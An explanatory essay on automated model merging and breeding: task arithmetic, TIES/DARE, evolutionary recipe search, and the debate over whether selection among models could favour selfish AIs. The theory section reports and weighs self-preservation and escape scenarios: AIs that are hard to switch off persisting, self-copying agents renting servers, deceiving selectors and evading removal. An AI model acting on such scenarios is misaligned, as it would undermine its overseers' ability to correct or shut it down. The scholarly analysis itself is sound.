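# Automated model breeding: how far software has replaced people in selecting AI models

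## The steps of a model-breeding loop and the choices people make in it

Automated model breeding means letting software make new AI models out of existing ones, score them, and build the next models from those that scored best. The process resembles breeding dogs or wheat, where a breeder crosses parents, looks over the offspring and keeps a few to breed from, but here the parents and offspring are files of numbers. The human selector is the person who decides which models survive the loop, reach the public or become parents. People originally did all of this work by hand. Software now does much of it, but the work includes several quite different jobs, and a loop can run without people in one of them while depending on people in the rest.

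### Weights, open models and the Hub

A language model stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, called weights, which determine the output it computes from an input. A model with "7B" in its name has about seven billion weights. Training adjusts them, example by example, to improve the outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. Anyone who has the weights can alter them and, if the licence permits, publish the result as a new model.

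The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data that somebody has picked, such as medical questions or customer-service chats. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, because the existing model already handles language. To find out whether a change helped, developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and leaderboards, which rank models by their benchmark scores. Developers have recently begun to hand this work to agents. An agent is a language model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a command line and the web, so it can start a fine-tuning run, read the score and try again.

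The largest public exchange for models is the Hub, run by the company Hugging Face. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,500 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. Uploaders can record which model they started from, and these records form family trees. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million parent–child links. One tree in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) starts from IBM's Granite 3.1, which has eighteen children: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, which are copies that store the weights less precisely to save memory. Each of these children has one parent, while models with two or more parents come from merges.

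### Merging

Merging makes a new model by combining the weights or the layers of existing ones, without training. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, give the simplest version, a weighted average:

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1−λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parents' lists of weights, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the first parent's share.

Suppose a model has just two weights, and the base model is (2, 5). One person fine-tunes it for mathematics and gets (4, 5). Another fine-tunes it for Japanese and gets (2, 9). With λ = 0.5 the merged model is (3, 7), halfway between its parents. With λ = 0.75 it is (3.5, 6), closer to the mathematics model.

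Another method adds the changes each fine-tune made to the base model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and call the difference a task vector. In the toy model, the task vector is (2, 0) for mathematics and (0, 4) for Japanese. Adding both to the base gives (4, 9), which keeps both changes in full, whereas the plain average kept half of each. In general, each task vector has its own multiplier, so the person merging can strengthen one skill and weaken another.

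Adding task vectors works surprisingly well on real networks, with some loss of accuracy. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned image models on eight classification tasks. A single model with two task vectors added kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialists it replaced. With all eight added, the best model kept 91.2%. They also trained a small language model on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Skills can be lost when two fine-tunes change the same weight in opposite directions. For example, adding the task vectors (2, 0) and (−2, 0) leaves the base model unchanged, with neither skill. Several merging methods exist mainly to limit this problem. One method, TIES, discards the small changes, picks a direction for each remaining weight based on the larger changes, and averages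 only the changes in that direction.

All this arithmetic assumes that the number in a given position does the same job in each parent. That assumption fails for two networks that started from different random weights, because units in the same layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. One training run might end at (1, 9) and another at (9, 1). These are equivalent networks, but their average, (5, 5), is a different network and probably a useless one. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the number of equivalent arrangements as (n!)^k for a network with k hidden layers of n units each, so two independent runs will practically never reach the same one. Fine-tunes of a shared base avoid the problem because their units keep the places they had in the base.

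Parents with shared ancestry also have similar weights, because fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. This limits the damage that averaging them can do. Song and Zheng show that the loss of the halfway average, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, exceeds the mean loss of the parents by at most (C/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the parents' weights and C limits how sharply the loss can curve.

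Models can be merged without a common ancestor. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, reorders the units of networks that started from different weights so that they can be usefully averaged. Others build a "frankenmerge" by stacking whole layers from different models without changing the weights inside each layer. Akiba and colleagues note that good recipes for stacking take much more trial and error to find, and that almost everyone was using a similar one.

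### Letting a program search

A merge recipe consists of the parent models, the merging method and the mixing coefficients. Akiba and colleagues report that many people regard devising one as "a form of black art or alchemy" that relies on the model maker's instincts.

An evolutionary algorithm replaces instinct with a cycle of variation, scoring and retention. For the earlier toy parents (4, 5) and (2, 9), a program draws ten random values of λ, builds the ten merged models and runs each on a benchmark. It keeps the three values that scored best, makes ten new ones by nudging those three up or down, and repeats the process. After some rounds, the values cluster around a mixture that scores well on the benchmark. The score that ranks the candidates is called the fitness function. Real recipes can have separate coefficients for every layer, so they need a search method that can adjust many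 numbers at once, such as CMA-ES, which Akiba and colleagues use.

Ilharco and colleagues had earlier run something like one round of this cycle on public models. They fine-tuned a language model on four text-classification tasks, found 427 compatible models on the Hub, tried adding each one's task vector, and kept whichever did best on held-out data. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 78.1% to 78.6%. They stopped there, whereas a breeding loop would have used the winners as parents.

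A model-breeding program can run without anyone looking at the candidates. This is still artificial selection, like dog breeding, because a person wrote the fitness function.

### The seven choices

A breeding loop involves seven choices. Three are how to vary models, how to score them and which to keep. The other four are what a model is for, whether to put it online, whether to use it and whether to pay for its computing. Software could in principle take over any of the seven.

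| Choice | The question | How software could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What should the new models be good at? | An agent proposes its own targets |
| Variants | Which parents, method, coefficients or training data? | A program draws recipes at random, or an agent writes them |
| Scoring | Which test, and who or what marks the answers? | A script runs a benchmark, or another model grades |
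| Keeping | Which candidates survive and become parents? | A rule retains the top scorers |
| Publication | Does the model go online, and under what licence? | A script uploads every result |
| Adoption | Who uses the model or builds on it? | A program picks from a ranking |
| Payment | Who covers the computing? | A program spends a budget, or earns one |

### One merge, made by hand

Around the start of 2024, Maxime Labonne merged two models into a third, Marcoro14-7B-slerp. He explained how in a Hugging Face tutorial, *Merge Large Language Models with mergekit*, dated 9 January 2024. He used mergekit, a free toolkit by Charles Goddard, which Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) later described in *Arcee’s MergeKit*. Akiba and colleagues count hobbyists among the people merging models in this period, and everything Labonne used was available to hobbyists.

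Labonne set the objective himself. He wanted to build a general-purpose model of about seven billion weights as a worked example for his readers, and he measured it first by its place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six public benchmarks.

Labonne also chose the variant, and he made only one from this pair of parents, Marcoroni-7B-v3 and Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1. The second parent was already a merge of several models. He merged the two with SLERP, which moves from one parent to the other along an arc. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), a straight line passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is shorter than either end, while the arc passes through (0.71, 0.71), which has the full length. In the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to each other, the second parent's share ran from 0 at the bottom of the network through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 to 1 at the top. In the feed-forward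 layers he reversed the parents' shares. He had used the same numbers for a different pair of parents earlier in the tutorial, so he had hardly tuned them to this one.

Software scored the model, but Labonne chose the tests and submitted it by hand. The model averaged 73.01 on the leaderboard and ranked first among models of its size on 2 January 2024. He did not trust this result, because people could train models on the leaderboard's public questions, and merging the top models passes that contamination on. He thought it safe to assume that this had happened here, so he ran a second set of tests. According to its Hugging Face page, *Marcoro14-7B-slerp*, the model averaged 57.67 on these tests, against 52.57 for a well-regarded rival, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. The largest gain by far, 11.11 points, came on TruthfulQA, which the leaderboard also used. On Bigbench, the one component he believed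 had no overlap with the leaderboard, the gain was 4.68 points. Some of the advantage may therefore come from questions the parent models had been trained on. An evolutionary algorithm with the leaderboard average as its fitness function would not have checked for this.

The choice of which model to keep was less strict. The tutorial presents several merges, and Labonne says that another of them, Daredevil-7B, outperformed Marcoro14. But he built his next model on Marcoro14, training it further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (a method called DPO). *NeuralMarcoro14-7B*, a catalogue page from the hosting company Featherless, lists that fine-tune as the best model of its size on the leaderboard as of 8 January 2024. Daredevil-7B may have come too late to be used, but always breeding from the top scorer might have led to a different model.

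Labonne chose to run a short script that published the model. The script created a page on the Hub, filled in the recipe and uploaded the weights. Featherless' *Marcoro14-7B-slerp* (2023) gives the date as 29 December 2023 and the licence as non-commercial, which limits who may build on the model.

Labonne couldn't control whether others adopted Marcoro14, and most models get very little adoption. Wu and colleagues looked at 967,002 models of at least 300 MiB that had been on the Hub for at least 180 days, and only 66,909 of them, about 7%, had two or more likes. But Argilla, a company that makes tools for building datasets, fine-tuned Marcoro14 within weeks. According to Argilla's *distilabeled Marcoro14 7B Slerp*, the company wanted a reproducible way to test how much data quality matters, and Labonne had shared a training notebook that it could reuse. Argilla chose the model at least as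 much for convenience as for its score. Somebody then merged Argilla's version with another model, and Labonne fine-tuned that merge into NeuralBeagle14-7B, which Featherless' *NeuralBeagle14-7B* (2024) dates to 15 January. These were three further generations in seventeen days, and a person picked the parents each time. Hugging Face's *FrankenDPO 4x7B bf16* documents a model that another user assembled from several smaller ones, including Argilla's version.

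Download counts are a less reliable measure of who adopts what. Marcoro14's page has shown 4,899 downloads for a single month, but Wu and colleagues point out that downloads include automated retrievals by other software, so that figure is not a count of people. Another user reran Labonne's recipe with one parent swapped and gave the resulting model the same name. It got 3 downloads in a month, according to its Hugging Face page, *Marcoro14-7B-slerp*. The swap may have made the model worse, or people may not have heard of it.

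Labonne had little to pay. The merge took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and a free cloud machine was enough to try out the result. Other people had already paid the large costs when they decided to train Mistral-7B, the family's ancestor, and to fine-tune its descendants. The leaderboard's test run also cost something, but the tutorial doesn't say who paid for it.

People made the decisions at all seven points, though software carried out much of the work. Labonne later handed at least part of one decision to software. Hugging Face's *LlamaBarcenas-7B* describes a newer model, from an account named "automerger", as an automated merge by Labonne. The phrase suggests that software now makes the variants, but it doesn't show who set the objective, who looks at the scores, who will use the model or who pays. "Removing the human selector" can mean removing a person from any one of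 the seven choices, so people may still make the other six.

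## Theory: when selection among models stops being human selection

Software can take over several of the seven choices in a breeding loop while a person still effectively decides what the loop breeds. Handing over one more choice may then change very little, or it may mean that no person decides this any more. Biologists have worked on a version of this problem since Darwin, who used selective breeding on farms to explain natural selection.

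### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions that together are enough for evolution by natural selection. Members of a population must differ (variation), the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents (heredity). None of these conditions is specific to genes or living things, so they can be applied to AI models.

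Models easily meet the condition of variation. The millions of models on the Hub differ in size, training data and skill, and anyone can add another by changing one coefficient in a merge recipe.

Heredity is, if anything, stronger in models than in animals. A puppy gets half of each parent's genes, while a fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights and changes them only slightly. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) counts any similarity between one generation and the next as inheritance. By that standard, a model trained from scratch still inherits something if its developers reuse an older model's dataset or architecture.

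A model's fitness is the number of derivatives that people or programs build from it. This number varies, since Granite 3.1 has many recorded children while plenty of uploads have none. But the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's original wording also requires fitness itself to be heritable, so models with many derivatives must tend to have derivatives that also have many of their own.

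Hendrycks's appendix gives a still stricter version, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a trait evolves by natural selection only if it helps to cause the difference in offspring. This condition is the hardest to check on the Hub. Argilla built on Marcoro14 partly for convenience, and might have chosen a somewhat worse model if it had come with the same training notebook. Boudry and Friederich treat this as a matter of degree, so that a case is closer to textbook natural selection the more an individual's success depends on its own features.

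So models meet the three basic conditions, at least loosely. But the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and dogs bred by people in a kennel meet them too.

### Darwin's three kinds of selection

Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* by discussing breeders. Boudry and Friederich describe how he moved from methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, to unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without planning to change the breed, and then to natural selection, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

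Suppose, as an example of methodical selection among models, that a hospital wants a model that summarises patients' notes, so a developer keeps breeding from the merged models that summarise best.

An example of unconscious selection would be thousands of Hub users each building on the model they most enjoy talking to. After several generations, the typical model may flatter its users more than its ancestors did, even though none of these users was trying to change models in general. Much of what hobbyists do on the Hub is probably unconscious selection, since most of them are looking for a good starting point for one project.

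Natural selection would need something like an agent that copies its own weights onto servers and pays to rent them. If the copies differ slightly, those that are better at finding cheap servers will leave more copies without anyone selecting them. The clearest working example is Tierra, a sealed digital environment where programs much simpler than language models copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. According to Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, such systems have produced parasites, and parasites of parasites, that nobody set out to breed.

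Human selection can therefore weaken in two ways. People may keep choosing the parents without choosing how the population changes, as in unconscious selection, or they may stop choosing the parents.

### Who writes the score and who controls the copying

Suppose a developer writes a test of medical knowledge and leaves a program running for a month to breed models that score well on it. This is still artificial selection, because her test explains which models survived. If she had written a test of legal knowledge, the program would have bred different models.

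She may not get what she wanted, for instance if her questions have leaked into some models' training data. Plant breeders also get unwanted results, such as the potato varieties Boudry and Friederich mention, which turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Those potatoes were still the product of breeding, and so are models that have memorised the answers to a test.

It is less clear whether people are still doing the selecting when the software also writes the score. Suppose a developer asks an agent to "breed useful models" and the agent decides what counts as useful. One can argue that this is still artificial selection, because the developer set the purpose and can stop the process. Similarly, a kennel's dogs are still artificially selected when the owner hires a manager to choose them.

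The opposing argument is that the developer's purpose may no longer explain the result. If each generation of models writes the test for the next, one family may happen to write questions in a style that its own descendants handle well. That family will spread even if its answers are no use to anyone. Nobody chose the style, and the developer may never notice it. The family's spread is natural selection because it follows from a trait of the models themselves.

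Each argument seems right for a different set-up. If one fixed model writes all the tests and the loop never breeds from it, that model resembles the kennel manager. The comparison fails if the loop also breeds the models that write the tests, because the selection criterion is then an inherited trait like any other.

Boudry and Friederich also suggest that a very capable AI might plan its own successors according to explicit criteria, and they see no reason to think this would be blinder than human breeding. If they are right, human selection could end without natural selection taking over. That would be little comfort to people who want to stay in control, but it leads to different predictions than natural selection does about what the loop will produce.

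Human selection ends most clearly when a model's own earnings determine how much it is copied. Suppose that a model sells translations, and its earnings automatically pay for computing on which more copies run. Variants that earn more than they cost will multiply, while the others shut down. Customers choose a translation, but none of them decides which model gets copied. Boudry and Friederich use control of reproduction as the usual test of domestication, and they note that biologists often consider house cats only partly domesticated, because most cats choose their own mates. The translation model is similar, because people pay for its work but don't control its reproduction. If an owner instead collects the earnings and decides which variants to expand, the owner is selecting the models, as in an ordinary business.

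### Measuring selection with the Price equation

Arguments about who is selecting would be easier to settle with numbers. George Price's equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from differences between parents and offspring:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a trait, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and w is the number of derivatives the model has. A bar marks an average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w,z), is the average of w times z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is negative when models with more of the trait tend to have fewer derivatives. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a model and its derivatives, and E is the average over the parents.

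The following numbers are invented. The last two columns divide each model's derivatives by who or what picked it as a parent.

| Model | Refusal rate (z) | Derivatives (w) | Picked by people | Picked by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The refusal rate, z, averages 0.7, and the number of derivatives, w, averages 2. Multiplying z by w for each model gives 0.9, 0.8, 1.8 and 1.5, which average 1.25. The covariance is therefore 1.25 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.15, and dividing by 2 gives −0.075. Averaging over the offspring directly gives the same answer, because if all eight derivatives refuse exactly as often as their parents, their average refusal rate is 0.625, which is 0.075 below 0.7.

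Now suppose that fine-tuning also makes each derivative's refusal rate 0.02 lower than its parent's. The last term is then −0.02, and the total change is −0.095. The extra drop of 0.02 is not due to selection, because it would occur even if all four models had the same number of derivatives.

Covariances add, so selection can be split into a part from people and a part from software. The derivatives that people picked are spread evenly, (1, 1, 1, 1), so their covariance with the refusal rate is zero. For those that software picked, (0, 0, 2, 2), the products with the refusal rate average 0.55, so the covariance is 0.55 − 1 × 0.7 = −0.15. Dividing by the overall average of 2 gives −0.075 again, so all the selection in this example comes from software, although people picked half of the parents. This split is an illustration, not a published measure.

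If the last two columns were swapped, the totals would be identical but all the selection would come from people. So nobody can tell from derivative counts alone who is selecting. Even a complete record of which parents software picked would not be enough, because the software might be applying a person's score. Settling the question would also require sorting the software's picks by where the criterion came from.

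The equation also can't show that refusal rates caused anything. Models C and D might simply be smaller and cheaper to fine-tune. The covariance would be the same, but Godfrey-Smith's condition would fail for refusals. Merges need a bookkeeping rule because they have more than one parent. The simplest rule credits each of two parents with half a derivative.

### Hendrycks and the case for natural selection

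Hendrycks argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. By this he means that they will behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, which requires no intention on their part. In his example, one AI is easy to switch off and another is so tied up with daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance. People will more often switch off the easy one, so the other persists, whether or not it has anything like a wish to survive.

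Hendrycks argues that the choices people make in this example, which look like artificial selection, are not very free. Companies pick whatever keeps them competitive, and a company that picks something safer but weaker loses ground to its rivals. He therefore does not find the distinction between artificial and natural selection productive, and says that on this view nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

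The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to biological metaphors for engineered systems because engineering something brings a kind of responsibility that people do not have towards true evolution. Her objection is a good reason to be careful about calling a company's decision "natural", but it doesn't refute Hendrycks, who wants regulation and other institutions to counteract the pressures he describes.

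### Boudry and Friederich's reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that the AIs will therefore be selfish. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. They accuse Hendrycks of starting from a definition broad enough to include breeding and then drawing a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

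They say AI systems are still domesticated in the sense that people control their reproduction. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself in the wild. They add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AIs for lethality.

The charge of switching definitions succeeds against the simple form of Hendrycks's argument. His stronger version assumes only that competition prevents breeders from selecting for meekness, so it applies even when selection isn't blind. If one laboratory removes a selfish trait and its product becomes less competitive, customers will go to a laboratory that left the trait in.

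Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety and a bad accident can help ruin an airline. They make a similar case for nuclear power. They concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and is more opaque, but they don't think either difference would favour selfishness.

The aviation example shows that competition need not erode safety. Whether the same will be true of AI depends on whether buyers can tell how safe a product is. A plane crash is hard to miss, but a company might take years to notice that it can no longer switch off its software, and it may have bought the next version by then.

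They also disagree about deception. Hendrycks worries that people will fail to select against selfish traits if AIs can work out what the selectors want to see. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI which hides selfish aims must already have them, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to stories about scheming AIs, but it is less effective against a more ordinary problem that Hendrycks also describes, in which people reward false answers because they believe them. A model can score well this way without having any aims, and a loop that breeds from the scores will produce more models like it.

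Merging alone seems a weak reason to doubt that natural selection could act on models. Boudry and Friederich also argue that traits in textbook evolution pass down separate branches, while AI developers borrow freely across branches, which weakens natural selection. Models on the Hub do have mixed ancestries, but Boudry and Friederich themselves list sexual recombination among the sources of variation in textbook cases, and merging two related parents looks a lot like it.

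### Evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels use the title term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral. Unlike Hendrycks, they don't claim that AI has already moved from the first to the second, but they think that current methods are getting close.

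Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and a program tests the results, as edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that in this system, two coding benchmarks chosen by people largely determine which agents leave offspring.

Their objection about open-weight models is harder to answer. Boudry quotes them as saying that, where copying is easy and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which models spread, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". He answers that selection by many people is still breeding, just as thousands of farmers produced the medieval crop varieties without a central programme. He adds that varied tastes make it less likely that all AIs will converge on one type, such as a selfish one.

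The Price equation helps show when that last point holds. Suppose one group of users builds one derivative each from A and B, of the same four invented models, and another group builds one each from C and D. The first group's picks would raise the average refusal rate by 0.075 and the second group's would lower it by 0.075, so the average would not change. But if both groups prefer C and D, perhaps because they read the same leaderboard, both lower the average and their effects add up. Boudry's crowd protects against a shared direction only if its members want different things. Even then, people are making the picks, and "ecology" seems the wrong word for them until software makes them by criteria that no person set.

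Müller and colleagues also doubt that domestication is a reassuring comparison. Farmers have mostly bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect who is in charge. Developers select AIs for cognitive capacity, the advantage that lets people control other species. Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. This shows that a system can gain skill without gaining a drive to dominate. But chess programs are a weak comparison for agents that use the web and write software. Boudry and Friederich themselves describe a chess program as having a narrow goal and no conception of what it is, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build AIs that do understand their own situation.

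*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the original paper, later ran a short commentary by Boudry and a response. In that response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will increasingly have to judge complex AIs by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case without explicit prompting. They grant that evolution did not produce this ability, but think it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. Given the stakes, they want regulators to act before the risk becomes obvious.

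Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged animals by outward traits for millennia without knowing the underlying genetics. That is true, but a breeder's mistake produces one dangerous dog, while a bad model can be on thousands of computers by the next day. He also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This seems too strong for open-weight models. If a model's answers impress people more than they should, more people may build on it, and its derivatives may inherit the tendency. This is still a kind of breeding, because people choose which models to build on, but deceptive answers can lead to more derivatives.

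Boudry agrees that AIs which reproduced in the wild would be dangerous, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. Müller and colleagues warn that attempts to remove such AIs would favour the ones that evade removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, but expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won and has caused no catastrophe.

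They differ more on how soon it could happen. Boudry says that a drive for self-preservation would have to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Hendrycks notes that the number of generations matters rather than the time elapsed, and that several AI generations could pass within minutes. Labonne and others produced three generations in seventeen days while picking parents by hand. An automated loop could reach thousands quickly, but by Boudry's argument they could produce such a drive only if the selection were blind.

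The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is of little use to a regulator who can't tell which one they are dealing with. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties of an AI system: whether it can create new instances by itself, whether changes persist in later versions, what produces variation, what exerts selection, and what it can access, such as web browsers and cloud computing. The first four are roughly Lewontin's conditions plus copying. Fine-tunes and merges on the Hub already supply variation and heredity, so the properties to watch there are whether copying happens without a person and what exerts selection.

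Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, including records of merges. These records would provide some of the data needed to apply the Price equation. To isolate human selection, developers would also have to record who or what picked each parent and who wrote the selection criterion.

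## Experiments that search automatically for merge recipes

In the first experiments with automatic merging, researchers picked the parent models and wrote the selection criterion, and software only had to find the mixing coefficients. Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo called their method Evolutionary Model Merge.

This method evolves merge recipes. The program builds every candidate model from the same original parents, scores it, and uses the score only to decide which recipes to try next. Unlike M2N2, a later system that breeds from its own merges, it does not use good merges as parents.

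### Two numbers for each parent

Akiba and colleagues wanted a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese. They chose three parents by hand, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B: Shisa Gamma, which is good at Japanese, and WizardMath and Abel, which are good at mathematics in English. They combined the three models with TIES and DARE, a second method for limiting conflicts between parents.

Suppose two parent models differ from their base model in four weights, by (3, 0.1, −2, 1) and (1, 2, 3, −0.2). TIES first sets the small changes, 0.1 and −0.2, to zero. It then picks a sign for each position by adding the remaining changes. In the third position, −2 and 3 add up to 1, so the sign is positive and TIES drops the −2. Finally, it averages the surviving changes in each position, which gives (2, 2, 3, 1). A plain average would have given (2, 1.05, 0.5, 0.4), shrinking the second parent's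 change in the third position from 3 to 0.5.

DARE modifies each parent separately before the merge. It sets a random share p of the parent's changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p), so the total stays about the same. If p is one half, the changes (2, 2, 2, 2) might become (4, 0, 0, 4). When two parents each keep a random half of their changes, both have a change in only about a quarter of the positions, so they conflict less often.

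The recipe then needs two numbers for each parent, or six for three parents. The weight multiplies the parent's changes, and the density is the share of those changes kept. Akiba and colleagues also tried giving different groups of layers their own numbers, but this did not notably improve the results, which they attributed to having too few questions to search with.

### How CMA-ES searches

A person could tune six numbers by trial and error, but they interact, and each trial means running a model on a whole test. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, does this work automatically. It keeps a probability distribution over recipes, which one can picture as a cloud of points that is densest at its centre, and repeats four steps:

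1. Draw a handful of recipes at random from the cloud.
2. Build each merged model and score it.
3. Rank the recipes and move the centre of the cloud to a weighted average of the better ones.
4. Stretch the cloud in the directions where the better recipes lay, and widen or narrow it depending on how steadily the centre has been moving.

For example, a recipe might have only two numbers, with the cloud centred on (0.5, 0.5). Four draws score 40% at (0.7, 0.4), 38% at (0.6, 0.3), 25% at (0.4, 0.6) and 22% at (0.3, 0.5). If the two best count equally, the new centre is (0.65, 0.35). The cloud also stretches along the diagonal where the first number rises as the second falls, so the next draws will mostly test whether going further that way helps. Step 3 uses only the ranking, so the result would be the same if the best recipe had scored 90%.

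In the Sakana experiment, all six numbers started at 0.5, with a standard deviation of one sixth. The formula 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, where n is how many numbers are being tuned, gives nine draws per round. The program tried 1,000 recipes, or about 111 rounds, and the researchers kept the one that scored best.

The winning recipe had features that a person might not have tried. The three weights were similar and added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them. It also kept far more of the changes from the Japanese model, Shisa Gamma, than from the other two. Shisa Gamma's base model had received further training on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of Japanese text, so Akiba and colleagues suggest that more of Shisa Gamma's changes probably mattered and that dropping them at random did more harm.

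### Re-ordering the layers

The second kind of search changes the path that data take through the layers and leaves every weight unchanged. For example, data might go from the tenth layer of model A to the twelfth layer of model B. This method, which Akiba and colleagues call merging in data-flow space, automates the building of frankenmerges.

The number of possible routes makes the search difficult. If the parents have M layers in total and a route has T steps, each step can use any of the M layers or do nothing, which gives (M+1)^T routes. Two parents with two layers each allow 5⁴ = 625 routes of four steps. With 32 layers each and 60 steps, there are 65⁶⁰ routes, or about 10¹⁰⁹.

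Early tests indicated that many of these routes were bad, particularly those that repeated or shuffled layers from earlier in the model. So the researchers fixed the order by listing all of A's layers, then all of B's, and repeating the whole list r times. Each of the T = M × r places in the list has a switch that includes or skips its layer, and the row of switches is called an indicator array. For the tiny parents with r = 1, the switches (1, 0, 1, 1) give the route A1, B1, B2, and there are only 2⁴ = 16 settings. With r = 2, the list runs through both models twice, so a route can go from A to B and back to A.

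In the real experiment M was 64 and r was 3, which makes 192 switches. That cuts the number of possibilities from 65¹⁹², which has 349 digits, to 2¹⁹², which has 58. This is still far too many to try, but CMA-ES doesn't have to try them all. It treats each switch as an ordinary number, and the layer is in the route if the number is above zero.

A layer may get inputs that are too large or too small when they come from a layer it did not follow in its original model. The search therefore also tunes a multiplier for each jump between layers. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percent when the researchers set all the multipliers to 1 in a finished model.

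Part of the benefit came from leaving layers out. In a later test on larger models, the search skipped layer 30 of the mathematics parent, MetaMath-13B. When Akiba and colleagues removed that layer from the parent and changed nothing else, its score on Japanese mathematics rose from 8% to 10%.

### The Japanese mathematics results

The final test was the Japanese part of MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems. An answer counted as correct only if its last number was right and its reasoning was in Japanese. The last column below shows the average score on nine tests of general Japanese.

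| Model | Japanese mathematics (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (parent) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (parent) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (parent) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| All three merged, no search | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| All three merged, searched weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Abel and Shisa Gamma, searched layers | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Searched weights, then searched layers | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The gap between 35.2% and 52.0% is the fairest measure of what the search added. Both merges have the same parents and use DARE with TIES, but the 35.2% merge took its settings from a well-known guide to merging. The gap amounts to 42 of the 250 questions, much too large to be luck. However, a patient person would have tried more than one setting and might have narrowed it.

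How much mathematics the merged model gained is less clear. WizardMath solves 83.2% of similar problems in English, so its 18.4% reflects poor Japanese more than poor arithmetic. Akiba and colleagues looked at problems that a layer merge had solved and its mathematics parent had not, and found that in some cases the parent had reasoned correctly but in English. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from getting a model that could already do the sums to do them in Japanese. That is still useful to a Japanese user and takes less computation than training, but it is a smaller achievement than the jump from 30% to 52% suggests.

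Fine-tuning on the same data did less well. The researchers trained each parent on the questions the search had used, and the best result was 43.2%. The fine-tuned models also tended to get worse at general Japanese.

The layer search looks much weaker than the weight search. It raised Abel's score only from 30.0% to 36.4%, and the resulting model was larger, at 10 billion weights, and worse at general Japanese than any of its parents. Adding the layer search to the weight search produced eight more correct answers, which could easily be chance.

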